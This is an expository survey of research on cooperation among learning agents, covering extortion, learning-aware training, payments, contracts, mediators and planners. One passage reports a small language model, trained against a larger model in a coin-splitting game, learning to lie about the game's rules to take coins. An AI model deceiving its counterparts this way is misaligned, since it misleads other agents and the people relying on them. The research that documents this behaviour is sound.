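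The last experiment trained ordinary and learning-aware agents in the same pool. The ordinary learners kept making extortion more profitable than defection, while the learning-aware agents pushed each other from extortion towards cooperation. The learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other even if they had started by always defecting. Learning-aware agents trained only with each other could not escape mutual defection. None of them visibly learned during a long episode, so none could discover that its behaviour influenced what others learned.

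This account would also explain LOLA's success. A LOLA agent predicts the learning steps of an imaginary ordinary learner, but starts from its real partner's current policy. With few predicted steps, the imaginary learner still resembles the partner, so both pressures are present. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked many steps ahead. The policy of agents looking 20 steps ahead successfully extorted a new ordinary learner, so they weren't simply defecting. When the researchers added back the missing incentive to respond to the partner's current policy, the agents did better. The explanation correctly predicted what would restore cooperation, which is fairly strong evidence for it.

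The pattern also appeared in a two-player version of Cleanup. Agents trained with COALA-PG shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and fired fewer immobilising beams than agents trained with earlier methods. When COALA-PG agents played with ordinary learners, they left more of the cleaning to the learners. The learners still earned more than they did with the other types of agent, so a learner can be better off with an extortionate partner than without one.

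### Inferring a partner's strategy during play

Meulemans and colleagues' training pool required two kinds of agent, one that learned quickly and one that observed the fast learner over many games. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues, a Google team with some of the same members, showed that one kind of agent can do both.

The agents use recurrent neural networks to remember everything that has happened in the current game. This lets an agent adapt to its partner without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a partner keeps retaliating, the agent may start cooperating within the same game. Other agents can exploit this adaptation much as they would exploit an ordinary learner's parameter updates.

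Each game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. A fixed strategy consisted of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. No agent knew which kind of partner it had.

Weis and colleagues trained some agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, and others with predictive policy improvement (PPI). In PPI, a network learns to predict the course of the game and then simulates 15 rounds ahead to estimate which action will earn more. Across ten training runs, agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other, although each sought only its own reward.

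The researchers then removed parts of the set-up. Agents trained only with another learner ended up in mutual defection. Agents trained with the full range of partners did too if they were given each fixed partner's exact strategy, or a signal that the partner was another learner. An agent with this information can choose its response at once, so it doesn't need to adapt during the game, and its partner has no adaptation to influence.

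In the PPI version of the first test, the researchers also removed the fixed strategies from the initial training data, so that result has two possible causes. The A2C agents also collapsed, even though they had no such initial training.

Further experiments examined each step of the mechanism. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to find a good response within a game. When the researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two of these extortionate agents, trained together, then moved towards cooperation. However, some pairs trained with A2C later returned to mutual defection. The A2C agents had also learned irregular ways of exploiting their partners, which may not encourage cooperation as reliably as simple extortion.

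Weis and colleagues suggest that ordinary training with varied partners could be a practical way to get large models, which already learn in context, to cooperate. But their networks were small and played only one two-player game, in which cooperating takes a single move. The result with known identities also raises a problem for real markets, where a purchasing agent may easily recognise another developer's product.

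### A small language model exploits a larger one

Language models start out with some cooperative tendencies. Piche and colleagues trained several models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by ordinary reinforcement learning, with each model playing against itself for its own reward. The models ended up greedy in all three games tested.

Their hardest game, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand, and coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players send one message each and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. They earn the most together by being honest about their hands and giving all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns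 each player 50 per round on average. If both always demand all ten coins, each averages 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B in three ways and paired the resulting agents:

| Training | Reward with its own kind | Reward with a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both players' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
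| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A shared objective leaves agents vulnerable to greedy partners. The agents trained on the summed reward lose 32 points per round when paired with a greedy partner, although that partner earns barely more than two cooperators would. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment miss some of the gains from cooperation but lose much less to greedy partners.

The researchers then trained a Qwen agent to maximize its own reward against GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger OpenAI model that they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. Sometimes it lied about the rules, claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in one example it reasoned about the arithmetic without questioning the claim. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model,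 produced similar exploitation.

When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent in the same way against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, it could not gain an advantage over them and learned to cooperate. However, the comparison favours Advantage Alignment because its agents had trained on this game, while GPT-OSS-120B had not and was using its low reasoning setting. The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can be easy to exploit, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from Advantage Alignment rather than practice, or whether a stronger 2026 model would be deceived by the same lie.

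Advantage Alignment was also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in persistent greed, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. Simply telling a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two harder games.

### People as adaptive partners

People also adapt to their partners. If they adapt only to increase their own earnings, a learning-aware agent can be expected to extort them, as it does ordinary learners. Another learning-aware agent resists extortion by shaping the first agent's learning in return. A person can't do this with a deployed agent if its parameters no longer change.

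*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested how people respond. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing it was a program. Two programs were extortionate, including the one described earlier. The other two were generous. They always cooperated after their partner had cooperated, and sometimes cooperated even after a defection. Against all four, a person would earn the most by always cooperating.

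The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs. The two extortionate programs averaged 19 and 21 cents per round, and the two generous ones each averaged about 24. People cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68 per cent with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing extortionate programs never cooperated.

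Resisting the more extortionate program by cooperating 10 percentage points less cost a person about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues see this as a form of punishment, and more than half of the participants said that equality had influenced their decisions. The programs' strategies were fixed, so the punishment did not change them. But a developer that kept training its agent on such games would find that extortion earned less than generosity.

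Wang and colleagues suspected that people had resisted because they thought they might be playing against a person, or because 60 rounds were too few to learn the best response. They had 256 students play either the stronger extortionate program or the stronger generous one, for 60 or 500 rounds. Half the students knew their partner was a computer.

Extortion earned more than generosity only when people knew they were playing a program and played 500 rounds. Under those conditions, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26, and people cooperated with both about equally often. In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than mutual cooperation would have paid. When people didn't know they were playing a program, generosity earned more, and its lead was larger after 500 rounds than after 60, so longer experience alone did not make people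 accept extortion. Requiring artificial agents to identify themselves could therefore make extortion more profitable.

The program that is best for its owner may still be worse for the pair. Each program approximately fixes the relation between its own payoff and its partner's, which implies that people averaged about 1.65 per round with the extortionate program and 2.75 with the generous one. That puts the combined payoffs at about 4.6 and 5.0, respectively. An owner who chose extortion over generosity would gain 0.7 per round, and the other person would lose 1.1.

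Experiments with people also suggest that the success of extortion depends on the circumstances. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game than generous players, and came out ahead only through a €10 bonus. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort but succeed only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. Unequal power helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the more powerful players earned 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 if they didn't, while their partners' earnings fell from 22.1 cents to 16.1 under extortion. A purchasing agent acting for the suppliers'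 largest customer might be in a similar position.

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) analysed data from a repeated prisoner's dilemma and concluded that selfish learning can't explain how people behave when earning more conflicts with fairness. An agent trained to extort simulated selfish learners might therefore meet more resistance from people than its developer expected.

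McAvoy and colleagues also show that an agent can influence a selfish learner without extorting it. Their simulated learner follows a fairer rule, trying to make the two payoffs more equal when they are far apart and to increase their total when they are close. With the same costs and benefits as in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6 per cent of simulations, but most pairs cooperated when one learner used the fairer rule. The fair learner cooperates conditionally, and the selfish partner learns to cooperate once that becomes its best response. In simulations where players could also change their learning rule, the fairer rule often displaced selfish learning, as long as players changed rules much less often than strategies.

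Owners may still prefer an agent that extorts others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups of people elected representatives to play on their behalf. Voters tended to choose representatives who contributed less than those of the other groups and got the others to make up the difference.

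## Payments, contracts and mediators between agents

A learning-aware agent influences its partners through its moves in the game. It could also pay them to help, or all the parties could agree in advance what each will owe the others. Such payments and agreements are mechanisms, rules added to a game that change each party's incentives without making the agents less self-interested. With a suitable mechanism, a purchasing agent would forecast honestly because that would cost its owner the least.

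The players fund these payments themselves instead of having a planner set incentives from above, so at least one player must gain enough from the others' cooperation to be willing to pay for it.

### Paying for a pull on the lever

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, illustrate the idea with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever, for a penalty of 1. Neither agent gains by pulling the lever, so self-interested agents either stay where they are or lose 1 by going to a door that doesn't open.

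If the agent at the door pays the agent at the lever an amount p, the agent at the door keeps 10 − p and the other gets p − 1. Any payment above 1 and below 10 therefore makes both better off. Their total is 9 whatever the payment, so they can agree that a deal is worthwhile and still disagree about the price.

The simplest way to let agents pay each other is to add a "give reward" action to the ones they already have, but ordinary reinforcement learning makes poor use of it. Suppose agent A gives agent B a reward of 2 for pulling a lever. A loses the 2 at once, but B becomes more likely to pull the lever only after updating its policy, and the change may take many episodes to show. Ordinary training credits A's action only with rewards from the same episode, so it counts the payment but leaves out most of the benefit to A.

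Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), separates paying from acting. Besides its policy, each agent has an incentive function, a neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the others' actions and gives a payment for each of the others. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode with their current policies and payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase its game reward plus the payments it received.
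3. The agents play another episode with the new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function according to what it earned in the new episode.

In the last step, the incentive function tries to increase

own game reward in the new episode − α × payments made in the first episode

where α sets how much the payments cost the giver. To find out whether a higher payment would help, the method multiplies two quantities: how much the payment changed the recipient's policy, and how much that change affected the giver's reward. LOLA, the learning-aware method from the previous section, predicts its partner's next learning step. LIO waits until the partner has taken it.

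In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the recipient's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

payment for cooperating − payment for defecting − 1

Cooperating lowers the recipient's own reward by 1 and raises the giver's by 2, so the giver keeps raising its payment for cooperation and lowering its payment for defection. Once the difference between the two payments exceeds 1, the recipient starts to cooperate more. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation, though their proof does not subtract the payments from the giver's reward.

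### What the paying agents achieved

In 20 training runs of Escape Room, pairs of LIO agents came close to the maximum total reward of 9. Groups of three, in which two agents have to pull the lever, came close to their maximum of 8. Ordinary learners had negative totals. Learners with a "give reward" action solved the game in some runs and failed in others. A version of LIO that estimated the other agents' policies from their behaviour also succeeded, but it learned more slowly and still needed to know the others' observations and rewards.

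Yang and colleagues also tested pairs of agents in Cleanup on two small maps. One LIO agent became a full-time cleaner, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected nearly as many apples as a centrally trained pair, and clearly more than ordinary or inequity-averse learners, which cleaned the river and then competed for the apples. For most of training, the rewarding agent gave more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it began to reward misses too. It may have forgotten the difference because its partner rarely missed by then.

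In Cleanup, the agent that cleans is paid for its work, as a separate owner would demand. But the payments were not real transfers, because they added to the recipient's reward without reducing the reward from which the giver's policy learned. The incentive function also counted only part of the cost. The weight on that cost, α, was 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.0001 in Cleanup and 1 in Escape Room, although in Escape Room the incentive function learned from the cost at a tenth of the rate at which it learned from the benefit. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn which payments will change a partner's behaviour, but they give less evidence that an owner spending real money would gain more than it spent.

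LIO agents can also use payments to exploit a partner. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. With the first section's payoffs, the LIO agent would get 3 and the learner 0 before payments. A real payment just above 1 would be enough to keep the learner cooperating, but leave it barely better off than under mutual defection. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such exploitation.

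Their recipients can't refuse a payment either, though an owner might well want its agent to refuse some. If a supplier pays a purchasing agent's owner to order from it, the payment is a discount, but if the supplier can raise the agent's reward without paying the owner, the payment is closer to a bribe.

### When the payoffs change

An agent that has learned to pay 1.5 for help that costs its partner 1 will offer too little if all payoffs grow tenfold, even though the dilemma is the same. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the scale of the rewards during training in four patterns, which included steady growth, decay and sudden jumps. LIO continued to do well in four-player Coins, but cooperation deteriorated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two-player Coins and 12-player Harvest.

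The DRIVE method sets incentives from the differences between agents' rewards, so the incentives grow and shrink with the payoffs. When one of two agents has just done at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to the other. The second agent subtracts this number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the second subtracts it from its own.

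If one player in the prisoner's dilemma keeps defecting while the other cooperates, the defector reports 3. The cooperator's average is 0, so the difference is −3. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 3. DRIVE thus fines lone defection, which makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. In the experiments, agents trained with DRIVE kept cooperating under all four patterns, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero.

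But DRIVE works only if the agents report truthfully. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply could impose an undeserved penalty, and they expect an agent that withholds its reports to lose the benefits of the exchange. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, an agent that defects against a cooperator and ignores the exchange keeps its payoff of 3, while taking part would earn it at most 2. DRIVE determines how large the fine should be, but a self-interested owner still needs a reason to accept it.

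### From gifts to contracts

Gifting lets agents voluntarily give others some of their reward during play. In a game played once, an agent that has already received help gains nothing by paying for it. The helper can foresee this, so the possibility of a gift gives it no reason to help. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) cites a proof that gifting can't change a game's equilibria. LIO avoids the problem because its recipients learn from past payments, but once they stop learning, the giver does better if it stops paying.

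Once agents agree to a contract, the giver can no longer choose whether to pay. In Christoffersen and colleagues' scheme, one agent proposes a contract before the game begins. The contract sets out how much reward the agents will transfer to each other for particular actions in particular situations, and it can include a payment on signing. The transfers always add up to zero, so they create no new reward. If any agent vetoes the proposal, they all play the original game. If everyone accepts, the transfers are binding, though the agents can still choose any action.

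For the prisoner's dilemma, a one-line contract is enough: a player who defects while the other cooperates must pay the other an amount p. A lone defector then gets 3 − p, and a lone cooperator gets p. If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − p. If the partner defects, cooperating earns p and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is better in both cases as long as p is more than 1. With p = 1.5, the payoffs are:

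| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

When both players cooperate, neither pays anything. Each expects a reward of 2 with the contract and 1 without it, so both have reason to sign. Like a shared objective, the contract works even if they meet only once, but it doesn't require either player to care about the other's reward.

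### Why the best contract can be an unfair one

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a much more general result about games in which every agent sees the full state and contracts can attach large enough payments to every combination of state and actions. They show that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of such a game with contracts gives the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, including points that the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats. In Cleanup, for example, an agent might threaten never to clean, even under a contract that paid it well for cleaning. The threat is empty because the agent would do better to clean if the contract came into force.

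The proof starts from the fact that the other agents will refuse a contract that leaves them worse off than having none. The proposer can therefore get at most the highest possible total payoff minus what the others would earn without a contract. It can get this amount by setting a prohibitive fine for any departure from the best joint plan and signing payments that leave the others exactly as well off as they would be without a contract. Since the proposer keeps everything above what the others would have earned anyway, it wants the total to be as high as possible.

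In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer would therefore add a signing fee of 1 to the contract above. Its partner would get 2 − 1 = 1, the same as with no contract, and the proposer would get 3. If the partner refused because it gained nothing, the proposer could lower the fee to 0.99. The contract raises the total payoff from 2 to 4, and the proposer takes almost all of the increase.

This may not matter if one company owns all the agents. If they have separate owners, the right to make the proposal could be worth more than anything that happens in the game. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers to make outcomes fairer, but the limit may rule out the contracts that would produce the highest total payoff. Letting the agents take turns proposing doesn't solve the problem either. The theorem no longer holds with two proposers, because an agent may use its own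 turn to improve what it would get by refusing the other's later offer.

The proof also assumes that each agent's vote decides whether the contract takes effect. But when a contract needs everyone's consent and two agents both intend to refuse, neither can bring it into force alone, so neither loses anything by refusing. In a 2026 comparison of cooperation mechanisms among language models, contracts also require the players' acceptance, and it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and then defect. A good contract may therefore fail because each party expects the others to reject it.

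### Observing and enforcing the terms

A contract can depend only on what the parties can check. Christoffersen and colleagues assume that everyone sees the full state and usually everyone's actions. They also show that the actions need not be visible if the next state always reveals who departed from the plan.

The twelve manufacturers would have more trouble. They could agree on a fee for any parts that a buyer asks for and then declines, since the suppliers know both amounts. But in a shortage, a buyer that has doubled its forecast receives only part of what it asked for and declines nothing. To catch that buyer, the contract would have to depend on how many parts the buyer's factory really needed, which only the factory's owner knows.

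Nobody can breach a contract in this model either, because the transfers happen automatically. Real owners would need another way to ensure payment, and Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) list several. Owners may keep their word to protect their reputations, or they may go to court. Smart contracts, which are programs that make a payment when set conditions are met, need no court. Agents might also act through programs that can inspect one another before committing. The manufacturers could leave deposits with a third party, so that a buyer who broke the rules couldn't refuse to pay. All these methods enforce a payment once the facts are clear, but they can't reveal how many parts a factory needed.

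### Learning to write and accept contracts

Early in training on a game with contracts, agents haven't yet learned to play under any contract, so they can't tell which ones are good. A proposer may settle on a poor contract because the other agents happened to respond badly to a better one.

Christoffersen and colleagues' training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), has two phases. For the first nine tenths of training, the program imposes contracts at random and the agents learn to play under each of them. The program then freezes this behaviour and trains the agents only to propose contracts and to accept or reject them. By then, the agents have a reasonable estimate of what each contract would be worth to them.

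The researchers tested MOCA in five games with two, four and eight agents, running each version five times. In each game, they fixed the form of the contract and let the agents choose a single number. In Cleanup, the number was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removed. In Harvest, it was a fine of up to 10 for eating an apple that had fewer than four others nearby.

Payments can make agents willing to cooperate when doing so would otherwise leave them worse off. In a game called Emergency Merge, several cars approach a merge with an ambulance behind them. For each step of delay, the ambulance loses 100 and each car loses 1. Giving way greatly raises the total reward but leaves the cars worse off, so they wouldn't agree to do it without payment. The ambulance therefore offers a contract that pays each car according to how far behind the ambulance it is at the merge,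 and charges any car that is ahead.

In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, agents trained with MOCA together earned about as much as a single controller that chose every agent's actions, or more. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there was room for both agents and separate, selfish training did best. Wherever there was a real dilemma, agents that could only make gifts did worse than those with contracts. In the public goods game, where the best action is trivial to carry out, ordinary training with contracts did better than MOCA in larger groups.

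The single controller has trouble learning when there are many combinations of actions, so matching it doesn't mean reaching the best possible outcome. MOCA's training was easier than a real negotiation, because a proposal needed the approval of only two randomly chosen agents, even in groups of eight. Christoffersen and colleagues had also worked out in advance which behaviour each contract should pay for, so the agents only had to find the price. They name this hand-design as an obstacle to using contracts in more realistic settings.

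### Promises made by one side

If owners could bind themselves to make payments without anyone's consent, this would avoid the voting problem. But *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the comparison mentioned above, cites a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that such one-sided promises don't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Here is an example of how they can fail. Suppose a lone defector earns 3.5 instead of 3 and the other payoffs stay the same. Owners A and B each promise to pay the other 1.6 for cooperating. Both agents then do best by cooperating, and each ends up with 2.

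But A can do better by promising instead to return anything it receives for cooperating, and to pay B only 1.1 for cooperating. The first promise makes defection A's best choice, and B knows it. Against a defector, B gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. A ends up with 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4. B has the same opportunity, so the original promises are unlikely to last. If a lone defector earned only 3, the same change would leave A with 1.9 and wouldn't be worthwhile. The incentive to change the promises therefore grows with the reward for defecting alone.

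Under a contract, A couldn't make this change unless B agreed, and B would rather keep its 2. Requiring consent therefore protects the agreement, though it also lets a group reject a good one.

### How much reward has to change hands

Contracts that list a payment for every action can become very long. Willis and colleagues study a simpler kind, in which each party commits once, before the game, to give others a fixed share of its earnings. Developers used similar reward sharing in training, but under these contracts separate owners would transfer real earnings. An owner would then have no reason to secretly make its agent selfish again, because the agent would already be maximising what the owner keeps.

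Under equal sharing, the most that players can keep while still preferring to cooperate is the self-interest level described earlier. Willis and colleagues give a formula for it. If a player who cooperates gives up d and the others gain c in total, each of n players can keep at most

c/(c + d(n − 1))

With the first section's payoffs, c is 2 and d is 1. Two players can keep two thirds, as before, but twelve players can keep only 2/13, or about 15 per cent.

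Groups can often do much better if the shares depend on who affects whom. Suppose the twelve stand in a ring, and each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. Each then needs to give a third of its earnings to the neighbour whose cooperation it relies on, and nothing to anyone else:

| How twelve players affect each other | Share each keeps under equal sharing | Largest share each can keep under the best arrangement |
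|---|---|---|
| Everyone affects everyone equally | 15% | 15% |
| Each affects one neighbour in a ring | 15% | 67% |
| One central player deals with the other eleven | 15% | 15% |

In the ring, the players can keep two thirds however large the group is. If a player affects everyone but its influence halves with each step round the ring, the share they can keep falls towards one third in very large groups. When everyone cooperates in the ring, each player gives away two thirds of a unit and receives the same amount, so no one loses from the transfers.

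In the game with a central player, the shares that the other eleven have to give up are more than is needed to win that player's cooperation. There are many ways to divide the surplus, so the players may disagree about it. Willis and colleagues suggest adding an imaginary player, the "lawyer", who collects the surplus and uses a rule agreed in advance to distribute it to those who cooperated.

Unequal shares can also assign roles. In one of Willis and colleagues' three-player games, the players' total earnings are highest when exactly two of them cooperate. Equal sharing can't determine which player should not cooperate. If the players choose that player beforehand, suitable transfers make each player's assigned role its best choice, but every player can then keep only 3/11 of its earnings.

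Finding the best shares requires a complete table of the payoffs for every combination of choices. With such a table, a laptop solved one 12-player game in under a second and a 17-player game in 86 seconds. The time roughly tripled with each additional player, so the method is impractical for large groups.

Some players won't want to join a scheme for sharing earnings. In the game of Chicken, a player gains by defecting only if the other player cooperates. In Willis and colleagues' version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 4. A player who is confident that the other will give way expects 4, so has no reason to join a scheme that leads to 3. Sharing earnings also requires the parties to know what each has earned, and an owner could try to hide some of its profits.

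### When the benefit cannot be transferred

All these schemes assume that a unit of reward is worth as much to the person who receives it as to the person who gives it. If one player in the prisoner's dilemma values money at half its face value, that player's fine for lone defection has to exceed 2 instead of 1. If the player cares about something that money can't replace, no fine will work. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object that is worth more to someone emotionally attached to it than to anyone else.

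A mediator can sometimes secure cooperation without payments, because how it acts for one player can depend on who else has delegated. Tewolde and colleagues study public mediators, whose whole plan the players know in advance. For the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Players can still choose their own moves:

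| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is at least as good as cooperating or defecting directly, whatever the partner does, and it is the best choice if the partner delegates too. The mediator cooperates only when it controls both moves, so it protects the player in a single round as reciprocity would in repeated play. However, a player who expects the partner to defect gets 1 from either delegating or defecting, and so has no reason to prefer delegating. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium.

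With more players, the plan must also specify how many have to delegate. Suppose twelve players each have 1 to put into the earlier fund, which triples contributions and divides them equally. If the mediator contributes only when all twelve delegate, each player ends up with 3 if they all do and 1 if anyone withdraws. Each player therefore has a strong reason to delegate, but a single refusal, even from confusion or distrust, leaves everyone without the gain.

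The mediator could instead contribute whenever at least ten players delegate. The scheme then still works if two players refuse, but each player would rather be one of those two. With ten players in the scheme, each of the ten gets 2.5 and the two outside each get 3.5. None of the ten would leave, because the contributions would stop and they would get 1. Neither outsider would join, because an eleventh contributor would get only 2.75.

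A mediator also can't compensate anyone. In Emergency Merge, the cars lose by giving way and the ambulance never gives way in return, so the cars have no reason to delegate to a mediator that would make them wait. In Escape Room, the mediator could toss a coin to decide who pulls the lever, giving each player an expected reward of 4.5, but only because the two players can swap roles.

### A person as one of the parties

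None of the experiments in this section included people, and the methods differ in how easily a person could take part. LIO is the hardest to extend to people. It adds a payment to an artificial agent's reward and calculates how that changes the agent's next learning step. Even the version that estimates other agents' policies assumes that they use reinforcement learning. A person can respond to a bonus, but the agent paying it would need a different model of that response.

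Contracts are easier, since people already sign them and courts enforce them. A person could also understand a contract with a single price, such as a fixed amount for each piece of waste, before agreeing to it. But people may reject some contracts that the theorem predicts they will accept. The proposer's best offer leaves the other party barely better off, and in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment many people gave up earnings to resist an unequal division. If a human buyer would reject a signing fee of 0.99 as unfair, an agent trained only with self-interested partners could lose a deal that would have benefited both.

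People also delegate to systems that act like mediators. Tewolde and colleagues mention drivers who let a navigation system choose their route. A human buyer could let a mediator submit the factory's forecasts, and nobody would need to set a payment for honest ones. But the mediator would need reliable information about the factory's stock and orders. If that information came from the buyer, the buyer could exaggerate to the mediator as easily as to the suppliers.

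## A planner that learns incentives for artificial agents

A contract needs the consent of the parties it binds, and whoever proposes it can keep most of the gains. A planner that sets incentives from outside the game avoids both problems if it can impose those incentives. For the twelve manufacturers, the planner might be a trade association that can fine its members and pay them bonuses. Each purchasing agent would still try only to cut its owner's costs, so the association would try to make honest forecasting the cheapest option.

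### Choosing rules for selfish players

Economists call this problem mechanism design. The designer chooses the rules of a game so that self-interested players bring about the outcome the designer wants, even though each player's preferences are private. Baumann credits the economist William Vickrey with pioneering the field.

An auction shows how good rules can make up for missing information. Suppose a supplier has one spare batch of parts, worth 10 to one buyer, 7 to a second and 4 to a third, but doesn't know these values. It gives the batch to the highest bidder but charges only the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, the first buyer wins, pays 7 and gains 3. The second could win by bidding 11, but would pay 10 for something worth 7. No buyer can gain by misstating its value, and the batch goes to the buyer who values it most.

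A planner and a shared objective are both meant to raise social welfare, but with a planner, each agent still learns to maximize its own reward. A developer who trains agents centrally can adjust each agent's policy to raise the group's reward, whereas a planner can change only the rewards agents receive for their actions.

With an unlimited budget, the difference almost disappears. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (*Adaptive Mechanism Design*, 2018) point out that a planner could pay each player the sum of the others' rewards, so that everyone's reward equals the group total. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 4 between them, and the planner would have to pay out another 4. A planner with a realistic budget needs cheaper incentives and may have to learn them.

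### Looking through the players' next learning step

Baumann and colleagues add a planning agent to the game. It observes the players' actions and gives each player a bonus or a fine, which is added to that player's reward. The planner learns to maximise V, the players' total reward from the original game, excluding these bonuses and fines.

As with payments between agents, a bonus affects V only by changing what the players later learn, which ordinary reinforcement learning handles badly. Baumann and colleagues therefore borrow the look-ahead from LOLA, the learning-aware method described earlier. The planner assumes that each player i will change its policy in the direction that most increases its own reward plus the planner's payments. It then adjusts its own parameters in the direction

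Σ ηᵢ × (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

where Vᵢᵖ is what player i expects to receive from the planner, ηᵢ is the size of the player's learning step, and ∇ₚ and ∇ᵢ are gradients with respect to the planner's and the player's parameters. The first factor in brackets measures how a change in the payments would redirect the player's learning. The second measures how much that redirection would help the group.

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, each act of cooperation raises the players' total payoff by 1, so the planner always has a reason to increase its bonus for cooperating. Once the bonus exceeds 1, the players start to cooperate more. The planner uses the same calculation as LOLA, but to benefit the group rather than the agent doing the calculation.

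To keep payments down, Baumann and colleagues subtract a cost for both bonuses and fines from the planner's objective, so the planner spends least on incentives it seldom has to use. If players cooperate a quarter of the time, a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating costs 0.375 per move on average, and a fine of 1.5 for defecting costs 1.125. If they cooperate 99 per cent of the time, the bonus costs 1.485 and the fine 0.015. In simulation, the planner learned to reward cooperation at first and then switch to punishing the rare defections, and its spending fell towards zero.

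### What happens when the planner leaves

Baumann and colleagues tested the planner in three games with two learners, who at first cooperated a quarter of the time. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 1 each in every game. The games differed in what a player got when only one of the two defected. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planner off and let the players continue for another 4,000. The last three columns show how often both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs:

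| Game | Lone defector, lone cooperator | Without a planner | With a planner | After it withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 0 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.5, 2 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 2, 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted only where it was already an equilibrium of the original game. In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so neither player gains by leaving mutual cooperation. But if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 2p + (1 − p), so cooperation is better only when p is above one half. Players who start out cooperating with probability one quarter learn to defect unless the planner pushes them past one half, after which they keep cooperating without its help.

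In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the partner does. That incentive was unchanged after 4,000 episodes and would be unchanged after two years of good behaviour. In Chicken, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium because a player gains half a point by defecting against a cooperator, so the 53.8 per cent might have fallen further with more training. It also varied widely between runs. A temporary subsidy could get all the manufacturers onto a common data format that each would then want to keep, but honest forecasting in a shortage would need a permanent rule.

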